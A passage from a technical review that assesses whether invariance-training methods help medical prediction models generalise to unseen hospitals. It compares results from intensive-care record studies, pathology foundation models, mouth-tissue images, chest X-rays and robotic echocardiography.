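The strength of a planted shortcut is known, but it does not by itself determine the harm. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, trained two networks to recognise breast MRI slices that contain a tumour, using only slices from one university hospital. In each training set, every slice with a tumour came from one group of patients and every slice without a tumour came from another, so V was 1 in both sets.

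When the groups differed in the scanner's magnet strength, the networks had a validation accuracy of 99% but scored only 52% and 55% on test slices without the link. When the groups differed in ethnicity, they scored 72% and 71%, compared with 77% and 79% for networks trained on 150 randomly chosen patients. People cannot tell the two kinds of scanner apart from the images, but magnet strength was evidently much easier for the networks to detect than either ethnicity or the tumours. Won and colleagues did not test a removal method, but their result means that a threshold measured with one shortcut may not hold for another that is linked to the outcome equally strongly.

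Cramér's V can place some real datasets on the same scale. It is about 0.07 for region and death across the three training regions in Zhang and colleagues' unmodified intensive care data, and about 0.11 for hospital and pneumonia in their Boston and Stanford X-rays. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, the two hospitals on which Zech and colleagues trained jointly, it is about 0.49. The maximum for those two hospitals is about 0.55, because V cannot reach 1 when the outcome is much rarer than either hospital's patients, so the link was nearly as strong as it could be. Combining the Emory breast-mass cases with the almost entirely malignant dataset described earlier gives 0.82.

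The link between hospital and outcome was therefore weak in the data on which Zhang and colleagues found no benefit, and strong in the best-known example of harm. But these are research datasets, which researchers often assemble by taking patients from one source and healthy people from another. Müller and Berens cite a COVID-19 X-ray dataset in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source. The link may be much weaker in records that a group of hospitals collects in routine care, and experiments with planted shortcuts cannot show how weak it is.

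Real data also contain many shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their methods helped more on altered records than on unaltered ones partly because each alteration created a single, simple variable to avoid, whereas the shortcuts in real records are subtler and harder to isolate. Müller and Berens add that a network may start using another shortcut once training has blocked the first. An experiment that plants one shortcut and measures reliance only on that one would not detect this.

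## Tests on unseen hospitals with patient records

Developers can retrain a prediction model on each hospital's own records, but this is slow and expensive, and a small hospital may not have enough data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a Dutch model that estimates the risk that a patient will have to return to intensive care. Three hospitals use it, each with a version based on its own patients' records. A model that worked at new hospitals without retraining would save this effort. To test whether invariance training produces such a model, researchers train on records from some hospitals, test on records from one they left out, and compare the result with pooled training. They plant no shortcut in these tests, so the link between hospital and outcome is only as strong as it is in the records.

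### Five methods on four intensive care sources

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, converted 334,812 intensive care stays from four sources to a common format. Three sources are single hospitals, in Amsterdam (AUMCdb), Switzerland (HiRID) and Boston (MIMIC-IV), and the fourth, eICU, covers 208 American hospitals. They trained some networks to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, and others to predict, at every hour of the stay, whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within six hours. The inputs were age, sex, height, weight, vital signs and laboratory results, with no diagnoses or drugs. But they also included a marker for every missing value, so the inputs still showed which tests clinicians had ordered.

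Models trained and tested on the same source had an AUROC of 0.838–0.869 for death, 0.823–0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749–0.824 for sepsis. The AUROC usually fell at other sources, by as much as 0.210 for a kidney injury model trained on Amsterdam data and tested on eICU. Models from the two American sources transferred best, particularly to each other.

A model whose score falls little at a new hospital can still do much worse than a model trained there. The sepsis model from eICU scored 0.749 on its own patients and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained on Boston's own patients scored 0.824 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score of a locally trained model, or local oracle, whenever the new hospital has enough data to train one.

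They then trained on three sources at a time, tested on the fourth, and compared pooled training with CORAL, VREx, GroupDRO, MLDG and Fishr. Fishr penalises differences between sources in the covariance of their training gradients. They did not test IRM or a domain adversary. They tried ten random settings for each model and chose among them using held-out patients from the training sources. The table gives the AUROC for kidney injury at the source they left out.

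| | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

Pooled training did worst at HiRID, where a model trained on local patients scored 0.826. VREx closed half of the gap between pooled and local training there, and CORAL and Fishr closed some of it. But VREx lowered the AUROC at the other three sources, including by 0.148 at eICU. It also lowered the AUROC for sepsis at all four sources, by 0.039 to 0.068. The sources differ in how common the outcomes are and how hard they are to predict, so VREx may have made the easier predictions worse by equalising losses across sources. A developer without outcome data from the new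 hospital could not have known whether it would resemble HiRID or the others.

Across all twelve combinations of outcome and source, the average change in AUROC was +0.001 for GroupDRO, −0.007 for CORAL, −0.010 for MLDG, −0.038 for VREx and −0.112 for Fishr. Only GroupDRO was never significantly worse than pooled training, and it was significantly better in two of the twelve tests. The significance threshold was p < 0.1, so about one test in twelve would cross it by chance.

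### Adding training hospitals

Pooling three sources roughly matched the best single source for each target, with some exceptions for kidney injury, but did not generally beat it. Pooling is still useful because a developer with several sources does not know which one would transfer best, and a bad choice could lower AUROC by 0.2. Extra hospitals therefore seem to help mainly by making it more likely that one of them resembles the new hospital. *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction* (2024), the journal version, concludes that good performance still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data. Pooling also did not solve calibration, as the pooled models often overestimated risk at the source left out.

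Rockenschaub and colleagues use the same idea to explain why, in 2021, Zhang and colleagues found no performance loss to recover when testing models across regions of eICU. With 208 hospitals in the data, almost every test hospital probably resembles at least one training hospital.

If they are right, extra hospitals both strengthen and weaken the case for invariance. A penalty needs several hospitals to distinguish shortcuts from signs of disease, but each extra hospital also tends to improve pooled training, which leaves less accuracy for the penalty to recover. Rockenschaub and colleagues ask whether the methods help most with an intermediate number of hospitals, but leave the question open. Their data could not settle it, because eICU supplied 182,774 of the 311,400 stays they analysed, so adding eICU adds many hospitals and many patients at once. The number of patients also matters by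 itself. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on intensive care records in which quadrupling the outside data improved predictions about as much as doubling the local data.

### An adversary on four hospital systems

Zhang and Li report the clearest result in favour of removing hospital identity. They trained a network of about 40 million parameters on records from three hospital systems and tested it on a fourth. The network predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours. Their method combines a domain adversary with a penalty on differences between the hospitals' best linear predictors.

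| | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | External calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Pretraining on masked records, then fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| Adversary and penalty | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed outcome rate. The adversary alone raised the external AUROC to 0.834 and the penalty alone raised it to 0.831, so each contributed about half of the gain. The site probe's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 39.7%.

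If these results hold, invariance improved external accuracy without reducing internal accuracy. That is plausible under Zhang and Li's assumption that hospital practice affects what staff record but not what happens to the patient. The assumption is doubtful for readmission, which depends partly on a hospital's discharge decisions. The unchanged internal AUROC is also limited evidence that invariance did no harm internally. It is an average over the training hospitals, and a model can lose all information about a hospital's outcome rate without ranking that hospital's patients any worse. Calibration is a better test of that loss, and internal calibration error fell slightly, from 0.031 to 0.027. If the adversary did make the representations match, large differences in outcome rates should have worsened calibration, so the rates were probably similar.

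Zhang and Li do not report those rates, so readers cannot check. They also do not name the hospitals, say how many patients each supplied, give results for each task or explain how they chose the penalty weights. They held out one hospital and did not repeat the test with the others. Their figures have no error bars, and the missing patient numbers make it impossible to estimate them. If 200 patients at the held-out hospital had the outcome, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.82 would be about 0.02, nearly as large as the gain. With 2,000 such patients it would be about 0.006. (Comparing two models on the same patients is somewhat more precise than these figures imply.)

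Zhang and Li's adversary enforces marginal invariance, so the experiment does not show whether the class-conditional version works on patient records.

### Holding out the Midwest

Two other studies compared training with an adversary to pooled training on eICU records. *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained models on hospitals in the Northeast, West and South and tested them on hospitals in the Midwest. The models predicted death and readmission within 15 days. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also held out the Midwest and predicted readmission, but its main experiments test changes in patients' insurance and in time period, not in hospital. The table gives the AUROC in the Midwest.

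| | Readmission, Wu and colleagues | Death, Wu and colleagues | Readmission, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.510 | 0.803 | 0.513 |
| Domain adversary | 0.538 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| Class-conditional adversary | | | 0.540 |
| IRM | 0.538 | 0.811 | 0.583 |
| MLDG | 0.525 | 0.797 | 0.543 |
| ManyDG | 0.549 | 0.814 | 0.602 |
| SLDG | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.595 |
| UdonCare | | | 0.621 |
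| Local oracle | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.693 |

The adversary beat pooled training in all three comparisons, but it closed only about a sixth of the gap between pooled training and the local oracle for readmission and a seventh for death. The class-conditional adversary did no better than the ordinary one. Both studies attribute the adversary's weak results to coarse groups. The adversary was trained to predict only which of three regions a patient came from, so the representation could still be used to identify individual hospitals within a region.

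The best methods in the table do not try to hide the hospital at all. ManyDG comes from Yang, Westover and Sun (2023), in *Many-domain Generalization for Healthcare Applications*, who treat every patient as a separate domain. During training, their method takes two records from the same patient, such as two hospital visits. One network turns each record into a list of features v, and a second network estimates from v the part z that is specific to the patient. A third network then has to reconstruct one record's features from the other record's z and its own outcome. Because this network receives the outcome separately, z has little reason to contain it and has to describe whatever else the two records share. The method then removes the component of v that points in the direction of z:

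h = v − (v·z / z·z) z

For example, if v = (3, 4) and z = (2, 0), then h = (0, 4). The predictor receives only h, so it loses any information along the patient's own direction.

UdonCare, from Hu and colleagues, uses the same subtraction but with groups of patients who have related diagnoses instead of individual patients. It finds the groups using a standard disease classification, in which heart failure, for example, is a branch of circulatory disease. SLDG, from Wu and colleagues, sorts patients into clusters by diagnosis, treatment and medication, trains a separate classifier for each cluster and blends their predictions. It does not remove any information. Its success at predicting readmission is evidence that adapting a model to different kinds of patients helps. When Wu and colleagues replaced their clustering procedure with a simpler one, the AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.553, close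 to the adversary's.

### Why the studies disagree

Pooled training scored about 0.51 on readmission in the Midwest, barely better than guessing. Almost any change to the training could improve on that, and the adversary's 0.54 is still too low to be useful to a clinician. A local oracle scored 0.68 to 0.69 in the same two studies, so the records do contain some signal. Wu and colleagues suggest that hospitals in different places apply different criteria for readmission. If so, part of the gap comes from differences in what the label means, and no representation can close that part.

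The Midwest is also an unusual test, because Wu and colleagues chose it for having the largest gap in a pilot study, and Hu and colleagues followed them. This is a reasonable way to test whether methods can recover lost accuracy, but the gains overstate what a developer should expect at an average new hospital. For predicting death, where the pooled model was already good, the adversary gained 0.005.

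Rockenschaub and colleagues held out each source in turn, and their results show how much the choice of test hospital matters. They compared five methods with pooled training for three outcomes at four sources, which gave 60 comparisons. In three of these, all for kidney injury at HiRID, a method gained at least 0.023, the size of Zhang and Li's improvement. In 19, a method lost at least that much. If they had held out only HiRID and predicted only kidney injury, three of the five methods would have appeared to work well.

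The error bars in these studies do not measure how much a result would change at a different hospital. Wu and colleagues resampled their test patients 1,000 times, which measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. Hu and colleagues trained each model five times, which measures the effect of random variation in training. Rockenschaub and colleagues calculated standard errors from five different splits of the training data. Nobody can estimate the variation between hospitals from a single held-out hospital or region.

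Tuning and implementation matter too. Hu and colleagues tuned the weight of one penalty in their own method separately for each main dataset, but took most other settings for all the models from a standard software package. If the package's settings suited pooled training badly, the alternatives would look better than they are. IRM gained 0.028 over pooled training in one of the two Midwest studies and 0.070 in the other, although their pooled baselines were almost identical. The difference between these gains is larger than the adversary's gain in either study. Hu and colleagues used only diagnosis and treatment codes as inputs, while Wu and colleagues also used medications and laboratory tests. The two groups may also have implemented IRM differently, because Wu and colleagues list it among the methods that need no region labels, although its penalty compares environments.

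Papers that proposed a new method mostly reported gains, while those that only compared existing methods mostly found none. Researchers may have put more effort into their own method or chosen test cases that suited it. That does not fully explain the adversary's results in the Midwest studies, where it was a comparison method and not the one proposed.

### The same methods under change over time

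Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested an adversary more thoroughly, though on changes over time at one hospital. They trained on the Boston hospital's intensive care patients from 2008 to 2016, treating groups of years as domains, and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. The networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the start of mechanical ventilation. They also tried IRM, CORAL, MMD and GroupDRO, and trained 20 networks for each combination of method and outcome.

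Unlike the models in Zhang and colleagues' eICU experiment, these had lost performance that a better training method might recover. Models trained on pooled data from the earlier years scored up to 0.071 lower in AUROC than a model trained on the 2017–2019 patients. But no method consistently improved on pooled training. Some were significantly better and some significantly worse, and the differences were mostly small. Tuning usually selected penalties too weak to have much effect, and stronger penalties did not help either.

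Giving the adversary 1,500 records from the target years, without outcomes, made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues translated the sepsis results into a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. Pooled training missed three of the 11 and raised 29 false alarms. The adversary also missed three and raised 28.

This result does not prove that an adversary would fail between hospitals. Records probably differ less between years at one hospital than between institutions, so the adversary may have had less to remove. But the result does show that invariance training can fail to help even when a model performs considerably worse on new patients.

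### A milder penalty on nine databases

Londschien and colleagues used more varied data than any of these studies, with 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases on three continents. They trained on six American and European databases, five of which contain only adults. To test on one of these six, they trained on the other five. They used the remaining three databases only for testing because they were so different: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparse records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital whose database contains only patients with suspected infections.

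Their method, anchor regression, penalises a model if its average error differs between databases. For a numerical outcome, it minimises

Σₖ [ sum of squared errors at k + (γ − 1) × nₖ × (average error at k)² ]

where nₖ is the number of observations in database k, and one patient can contribute many. At γ = 1 this is pooled training. Suppose a model's predictions are 0.1 too high on average in one database of 100 observations and 0.1 too low in another of the same size. Each database then adds (γ − 1) × 100 × 0.01 to the total, so at γ = 5 the penalty is 8. The penalty does not require the databases to be indistinguishable. A model that recognised each one could even satisfy it by adding a suitable constant to the predictions there. Londschien and colleagues applied the penalty both to linear models and to models made of many small decision trees.

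The penalty's gains were modest and uneven. The tree model's squared error in predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead fell by about 1% at four databases and 3% at the children's hospital. To judge whether 1% matters, the researchers asked how many local patients a new model would need to match the transferred one. The penalty roughly doubled that number in the best cases, which included the older Boston records for the tree model and eICU for the linear one. It helped most often at the databases least like the training data. This agrees with Rockenschaub and colleagues' results, where the methods that clearly beat pooled training did so at the source where pooled training had performed worst. But at the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the transferred creatinine model, with or without the penalty.

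These gains are also the best that any value of γ could give, and a developer has to choose γ without outcomes from the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues left out each training database in turn and picked the γ that worked best on the omitted databases. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for databases similar to the training ones but too small for the three unusual ones. For linear models, the best γ also depended on the strength of ordinary regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small. Increasing that strength tenfold lowered the best γ about tenfold.

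The benefit may have little to do with hospital identity. When predicting lactate, the researchers replaced the database in the penalty with other groupings, including diagnosis codes and even individual patients. With every grouping, some γ above 1 improved the linear model's predictions at three of the databases, among them the Chicago hospitals and the children's hospital. Part of the gain may come from making the model more cautious in general. In the control experiment on tissue slides, replacing the hospital with a random label also kept most of the improvement.

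### Simpler models and measurements that change meaning

A 2026 study by Bohlen and colleagues of models moved between Dresden and Boston provides a baseline for invariance training, which it did not test. The models used 28 routine measurements to predict death, stays of seven days or more and readmission within 72 hours. The inputs excluded treatments and reasons for admission because these vary with local practice. Even so, every model lost accuracy when it was moved. For predicting death, AUROC fell by 0.06 in both directions with logistic regression and by 0.10 to 0.12 with a neural network.

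The best model at the other hospital was always either logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. The invariance studies on neural networks compare each method with the same network trained on pooled data, so some of the accuracy these methods recover may be accuracy that a simpler model would not have lost.

Bohlen and colleagues' results also show that the range of training patients does not fully explain how well a model transfers. Sharafutdinov and colleagues had found that a model transferred well when its training patients covered the range of patients at the new hospital. The ranges in Dresden and Boston overlapped by more than 90%, but models trained in Boston to predict long stays lost 0.15 to 0.20 in Dresden, while those trained in Dresden lost only 0.01 to 0.09 in Boston. This difference suggests that length of stay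 depends on how each hospital manages its beds and discharges, as well as on how ill its patients are.

The same measurement can also mean different things at different hospitals. In Boston, about 46% of patients had no recorded value for the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathed, compared with 1% in Dresden. Dresden's staff probably recorded room air, which is 21% oxygen, for patients who were not on a ventilator. A low value was associated with a lower risk of death in models trained in Dresden and a higher risk in models trained in Boston. Adversarial training could make the two distributions match by treating a Dresden patient on room air like a ventilated Boston patient on the lowest oxygen setting, which would make predictions worse. IRM could make a model ignore the measurement if both hospitals were in the training data, but the model would lose real information about who needs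 oxygen. Recording room air the same way at both hospitals would probably keep that information.

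## Tests on unseen centres with medical images

Invariance training may suit images better than patient records. What a record contains depends partly on local practice, but a piece of tissue is the same whichever machine scans it. Researchers can scan one piece on several machines to separate the effect of the machine from differences between patients. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, used two datasets of this kind. One contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. The other contains consecutive slices of the same tissue in 91 combinations of stain and scanner. In one network's representation, changing the scanner mostly shifted the whole cloud of points without changing its shape. This is close to the case in which hospitals differ only in how they record patients, where removing hospital identity does not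 reduce accuracy in theory.

In ordinary image collections, patients differ between hospitals along with the stain and the scanner. Colour also carries diagnostic information. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) gave a simple classifier only the colour statistics of mouth tissue images. It detected cancer with an AUROC of 0.725, partly because cancerous tissue takes up more of the dye haematoxylin. Removing every colour difference between hospitals can therefore remove some signs of disease.

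### The Camelyon17 benchmark

Camelyon17 is a set of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. WILDS, a public collection of benchmarks first released in 2020, made it a standard test of whether a model works at a new hospital. A network classifies small patches of the slides by whether they contain tumour. Developers train it on three hospitals, tune its settings on a fourth, and take the final score from an unseen fifth. The WILDS results also include accuracy at the training hospitals.

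In those results, pooled training classified about 70% of patches correctly at the fifth hospital, compared with about 64% for IRM and just under 60% for CORAL. Internal accuracy was between 92% and 95% for all three methods, and CORAL's was the highest.

The WILDS developers trained each method ten times from different random starting points, and scores at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of six to eight points. The standard error is therefore about two points for each method's average and about three for the difference between two averages. CORAL's deficit of 11 points is too large to be due to chance, but IRM's deficit of 6 might be.

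This was not apparent at the fourth hospital, where all three methods scored about 85% or 86%. A penalty computed on three hospitals can remove only the differences among those three. It does not determine how the network will treat a stain that was not in its training data, and the spread between runs suggests that this depended largely on chance.

Later networks do much better without any penalty. The pooled baseline of Bai and colleagues scored 88.5% in 2026, about 18 points above the first WILDS figure. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Bai and colleagues used a different network and planted an artificial link in the data. Their method reached 93.2%, but three general training methods from other researchers reached 91.9% to 92.5%. They did not test CORAL, IRM or a domain adversary, or report internal accuracy, so their study does not show whether the early deficits have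 closed.

### How strongly pathology models encode the centre

Many pathology tools now start from foundation models trained on unlabelled slides. If those slides come from many hospitals, a model might learn to ignore differences in stain and scanner even if it isn't explicitly trained to.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this on ten foundation models. They chose 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in a model's representation. Their robustness index is

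(neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, that patch alone would give 0.75. An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the representation more than the centre does. It does not mean that the representation is good. In this dataset, two random patches share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre 21% of the time, so a representation that contained neither kind of information would also score about 1.

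Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of Phikon, the older model it was meant to improve on. A logistic regression on the representations identified the centre of at least 93% of patches for all ten models, and of 99.3% for Phikon-v2. Always guessing the largest centre would have been correct for 25% of patches. The same kind of classifier identified the cancer type for only 69% to 83% of patches. de Jong and colleagues used cross-validation but do not say whether they kept all ten patches from a slide together. If they did not, the classifier could have recognised individual slides, which would raise both accuracies.

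The information about the centre also caused errors. De Jong and colleagues looked at patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type, and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer, so 20% of the misleading neighbours for these cancers would come from the patch's own centre if the centre did not matter. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from that centre.

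All five centres contributed training data for these classifiers, so the study did not measure accuracy at an unseen centre. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the influence of the centre afterwards without bias. Patients differ between centres, so the directions in the representation that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode disease.

Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, asked whether models that encode the hospital less are also more accurate. They compared eight foundation models on 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which have different scanners. Models that clustered slides less by hospital tended to be more accurate. Clustering explained 43% of the variation in accuracy with a simple similarity-based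 classifier and 35% with a trained one. With only eight models, neither relationship would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. PLIP clustered slides by hospital the most and was the least accurate, but its developers trained it on images from Twitter, which may explain both results. Here too, the training data included slides from both hospitals.

Jonah Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published a larger benchmark called PathoROB in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. It uses a later version of the robustness index, whose scores cannot be compared with those from the first version because the scale is different. Phikon, for example, scores 0.84 on the first version and 0.48 on the second. Kömen and colleagues also corrected the representations that existing models had produced, which made diagnostic errors less likely but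 did not eliminate them. Carretero and colleagues had less success with the correction method ComBat, which lowered the score in most of their combinations of model and dataset.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

Filiot and colleagues trained ten of the foundation models further so that their representations would depend less on stain and scanner. They call the procedure lightweight and label-free but do not describe its training objective or the images it used, so other researchers cannot repeat it or tell whether it resembles any of the penalties above. All four authors work for Waiv, a company that has released two of the fine-tuned models. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last two rows are calculated from the scores Filiot and colleagues list for each model.

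| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PathoROB robustness index | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Slide-level scores, 63 tasks | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured gene expression | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| Patch classification with a linear classifier | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Vulnerability to deliberately altered images (lower is better) | 35.3 | 26.2 |

The index and the slide-level average both rose for every model. The slide-level average combines AUROC with other measures on a scale of 0 to 100. Performance on ordinary patch classification did not change. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed information about the stain and scanner without removing much that was useful for these tasks.

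The improvement in the index may not be the reason the slide-level scores rose. Across the ten models, the correlation between the gain in the index and the gain in slide-level scores is only about 0.36. Phikon-v2 had the largest gain in the index, 0.34, but gained 1.7 points on the slide-level tasks, about the average. Midnight-12k gained half as much on the index but twice as much on the tasks. Any extra training on suitable images might have raised the scores, and Filiot and colleagues did not include a control that was trained for the same amount but not for invariance.

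The best evidence that the invariance carries over to new centres comes from the five Dutch centres in the Camelyon data, none of which supplied images for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representations of image patches from these centres clustered by centre, with no relation to whether the patch contained tumour. After fine-tuning, they clustered by the presence of tumour, with an agreement score of 0.67 (0 is chance), and the score for centre fell from 0.46 to 0.01. Three of the centres used the same model of scanner, and their patches formed a single cluster before fine-tuning, which means that much of the apparent hospital identity here is scanner identity.

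This shows that the representation changed in the right way at unseen centres, but not that a diagnostic classifier trained at some hospitals would do better at another. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not measure this, and their slide-level scores come from the standard splits of each dataset.

Filiot and colleagues also argue that corrections to the finished representation, such as matching covariances as CORAL does, cannot fully remove the scanner's effect. As evidence, they used the 480 samples scanned on five machines, taking a patch from one scanner and searching for the same patch among images from the others. With the original H-Optimus-0 model, this search worked well only on representations from the last few layers. The fine-tuned version reached the same quality about eight layers earlier and ended at 0.99, against 0.91 for the original, on a scale where 1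 is perfect. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the whole network, but they did not run CORAL or any other correction for comparison.

### Recoloured slides and a real second hospital

Hua and Zhou compared the main invariance methods under conditions that should favour them. They divided 1,224 images of mouth tissue from a public archive into five groups, each imitating a different laboratory. They left one group unchanged and recoloured the others to look paler, darker, or more heavily stained with one dye or the other. They trained models on four of these artificial centres and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each centre in turn. Cancer was equally common at every centre, so differences in outcome rates would not force a fully invariant model to make extra errors.

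| Training | Mean AUROC, held-out centres | AUROC, pale centre | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.894 | 0.869 | 0.150 |
| Domain adversary | 0.887 | 0.835 | 0.172 |
| CORAL | 0.885 | 0.810 | 0.099 |
| MMD | 0.889 | 0.831 | 0.090 |
| IRM | 0.872 | 0.801 | 0.105 |
| GroupDRO | 0.880 | 0.783 | 0.095 |
| Hua and Zhou's method | 0.906 | 0.892 | 0.120 |

None of the five established methods beat pooled training on average. They fell furthest behind it at the pale centre, which was the hardest centre for nearly every method. This resembles the early Camelyon17 results, where a penalty computed on the training hospitals did not prepare the network for an unfamiliar stain. CORAL, MMD, IRM and GroupDRO reduced calibration error, so they may be useful even where they do not rank patients better.

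Pooled training was a strong baseline because it already included colour jitter, which makes small random changes to the stain of every training image and so shows the network colours that no training centre produced. Hua and Zhou's own method goes further by showing the network two differently coloured versions of each image and penalising any disagreement between its outputs for the two. Both versions contain the same tissue, so differences between patients cannot be mistaken for differences between laboratories in this penalty. The method also matches representations between centres among images with the same diagnosis, and mixes the style statistics of different images inside the network.

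The new method's AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of pooled training. When Hua and Zhou treated each centre as one observation, the estimated gain was about 0.005, with a confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.025. They also found 14 images that appeared in the archive twice, once labelled as cancer and once as normal. Removing these and a few other duplicates, and keeping near-identical images in the same centre, raised the AUROC of both methods by about 0.015, which is similar to the new method's gain over pooled training.

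The same approach worked with a foundation model, Phikon, whose representations were left unchanged. A simple linear classifier on those representations reached an AUROC of 0.879. A small network trained on two colour versions of each image reached 0.923, and adding invariance penalties raised this to 0.934. Most of the improvement came from how Hua and Zhou trained the final classifier, and only 0.011 came from the penalties.

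These artificial centres are not unseen hospitals. The data include about five images from each of 230 patients, and the archive does not record which images come from the same patient, so one person could appear in both training and test data. Hua and Zhou therefore ran a second test on 1,264 images from 150 patients at other institutions. They trained on all five artificial centres and made no adjustments for the new data.

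Pooled training had an AUROC of 0.952 on held-out images from the training archive and 0.580 on the new cohort. Their own method fell from 0.945 to 0.502, which is chance. The difference between the two methods is within the variation between runs, but the falls of about 0.4 are not. They attribute the falls mainly to magnification, because the new images showed tissue at roughly twice the size. Another of their experiments fits this explanation: every method scored between 0.55 and 0.66 when trained at one magnification and tested at another. They did not train a model on the new cohort, so the attainable AUROC there is unknown. Training a network to ignore colour did not help when the new hospital differed in another way.

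### Chest X-rays from three sources

X-rays are not stained, but scanners, positioning and patients still differ between hospitals. In the 2021 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, no method reliably beat pooled training at the Spanish hospital. Bai and colleagues, however, report a gain when they combined the NIH images with two other American datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and held out each in turn. The average AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.842, an increase much larger than the variation between runs.

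Their penalty assumes that, among patients of similar age and the same sex, the choice of hospital is unrelated to unrecorded causes of disease or of its label. The assumption is doubtful for referral hospitals, which receive sicker patients of every age. For example, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and age and sex could hardly explain so large a difference.

In the control experiment, which used a random version of the hospital variable, the AUROC was 0.825, so about three-fifths of the gain did not depend on knowing the real hospital. The held-out hospitals may also not have been fully unseen. Bai and colleagues trained a small addition to a fixed pretrained network, MedCLIP, whose developers had pretrained the original version on images from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Pooled training used the same network, so this does not bias the comparison directly, but it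 makes the external scores less representative of performance at a new hospital. The study reports no internal AUROC, so it cannot show whether performance fell at the training hospitals.

### An adversary for scans from a robot

Soe, Yamauchi and Iwata (2026), in *Adversarial domain adaptation for false-positive reduction in hospital-to-robotic echocardiographic screening*, applied a domain adversary to ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a network to detect abnormal heart movement caused by a heart attack, using 10,000 examinations from a Tokyo hospital, half of them from patients who had had one. They tested it on 150 video clips that a robot had recorded from 15 healthy volunteers. The network correctly classified 90.6% of clips from healthy hospital patients as healthy, but only 65.7% of the robot's clips.

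Soe and colleagues continued training with an adversary that learned to distinguish robot clips from hospital clips. In one version, the adversary received hospital clips from all patients, and in the other, only from healthy patients.

| | Specificity, robot clips | Accuracy, hospital clips | AUROC, hospital clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65.7% | 92.3% | 0.961 |
| Adversary, all hospital patients | 86.1% | 89.9% | 0.948 |
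| Adversary, healthy hospital patients only | 89.3% | 91.1% | 0.955 |

The gain is large, and specificity improved for all 15 volunteers. Accuracy at the hospital fell slightly on 500 examinations that Soe and colleagues had not used for training. But for each volunteer they tested, the adversary had trained on clips from 12 others, so the robot was not an unseen site and this is domain adaptation.

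Soe and colleagues could not measure sensitivity on the robot's clips, because every volunteer was healthy. A network that classified every robot clip as normal would have had a specificity of 100% but missed every heart attack. They also chose the penalty weight that gave the highest specificity on two other volunteers, a criterion that would favour such a network. Raising the threshold at which the network reports a heart attack would have been a simpler way to raise specificity, but they did not test it. Sensitivity at the hospital fell only from 94.0% to 93.3% in the better version, but this is weak evidence of how well the network would detect heart attacks in patients scanned by the robot.

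The difference between the two versions follows from the bound on error rates. Half of the hospital clips and none of the robot clips came from patients with heart attacks, so a fully invariant model's two error rates would total at least 50 percentage points. The first version's error rates were 10.1% at the hospital and 13.9% on the robot clips, which added up to 24 points. Its representation therefore still separated the two sources, although the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 56%, close to chance.

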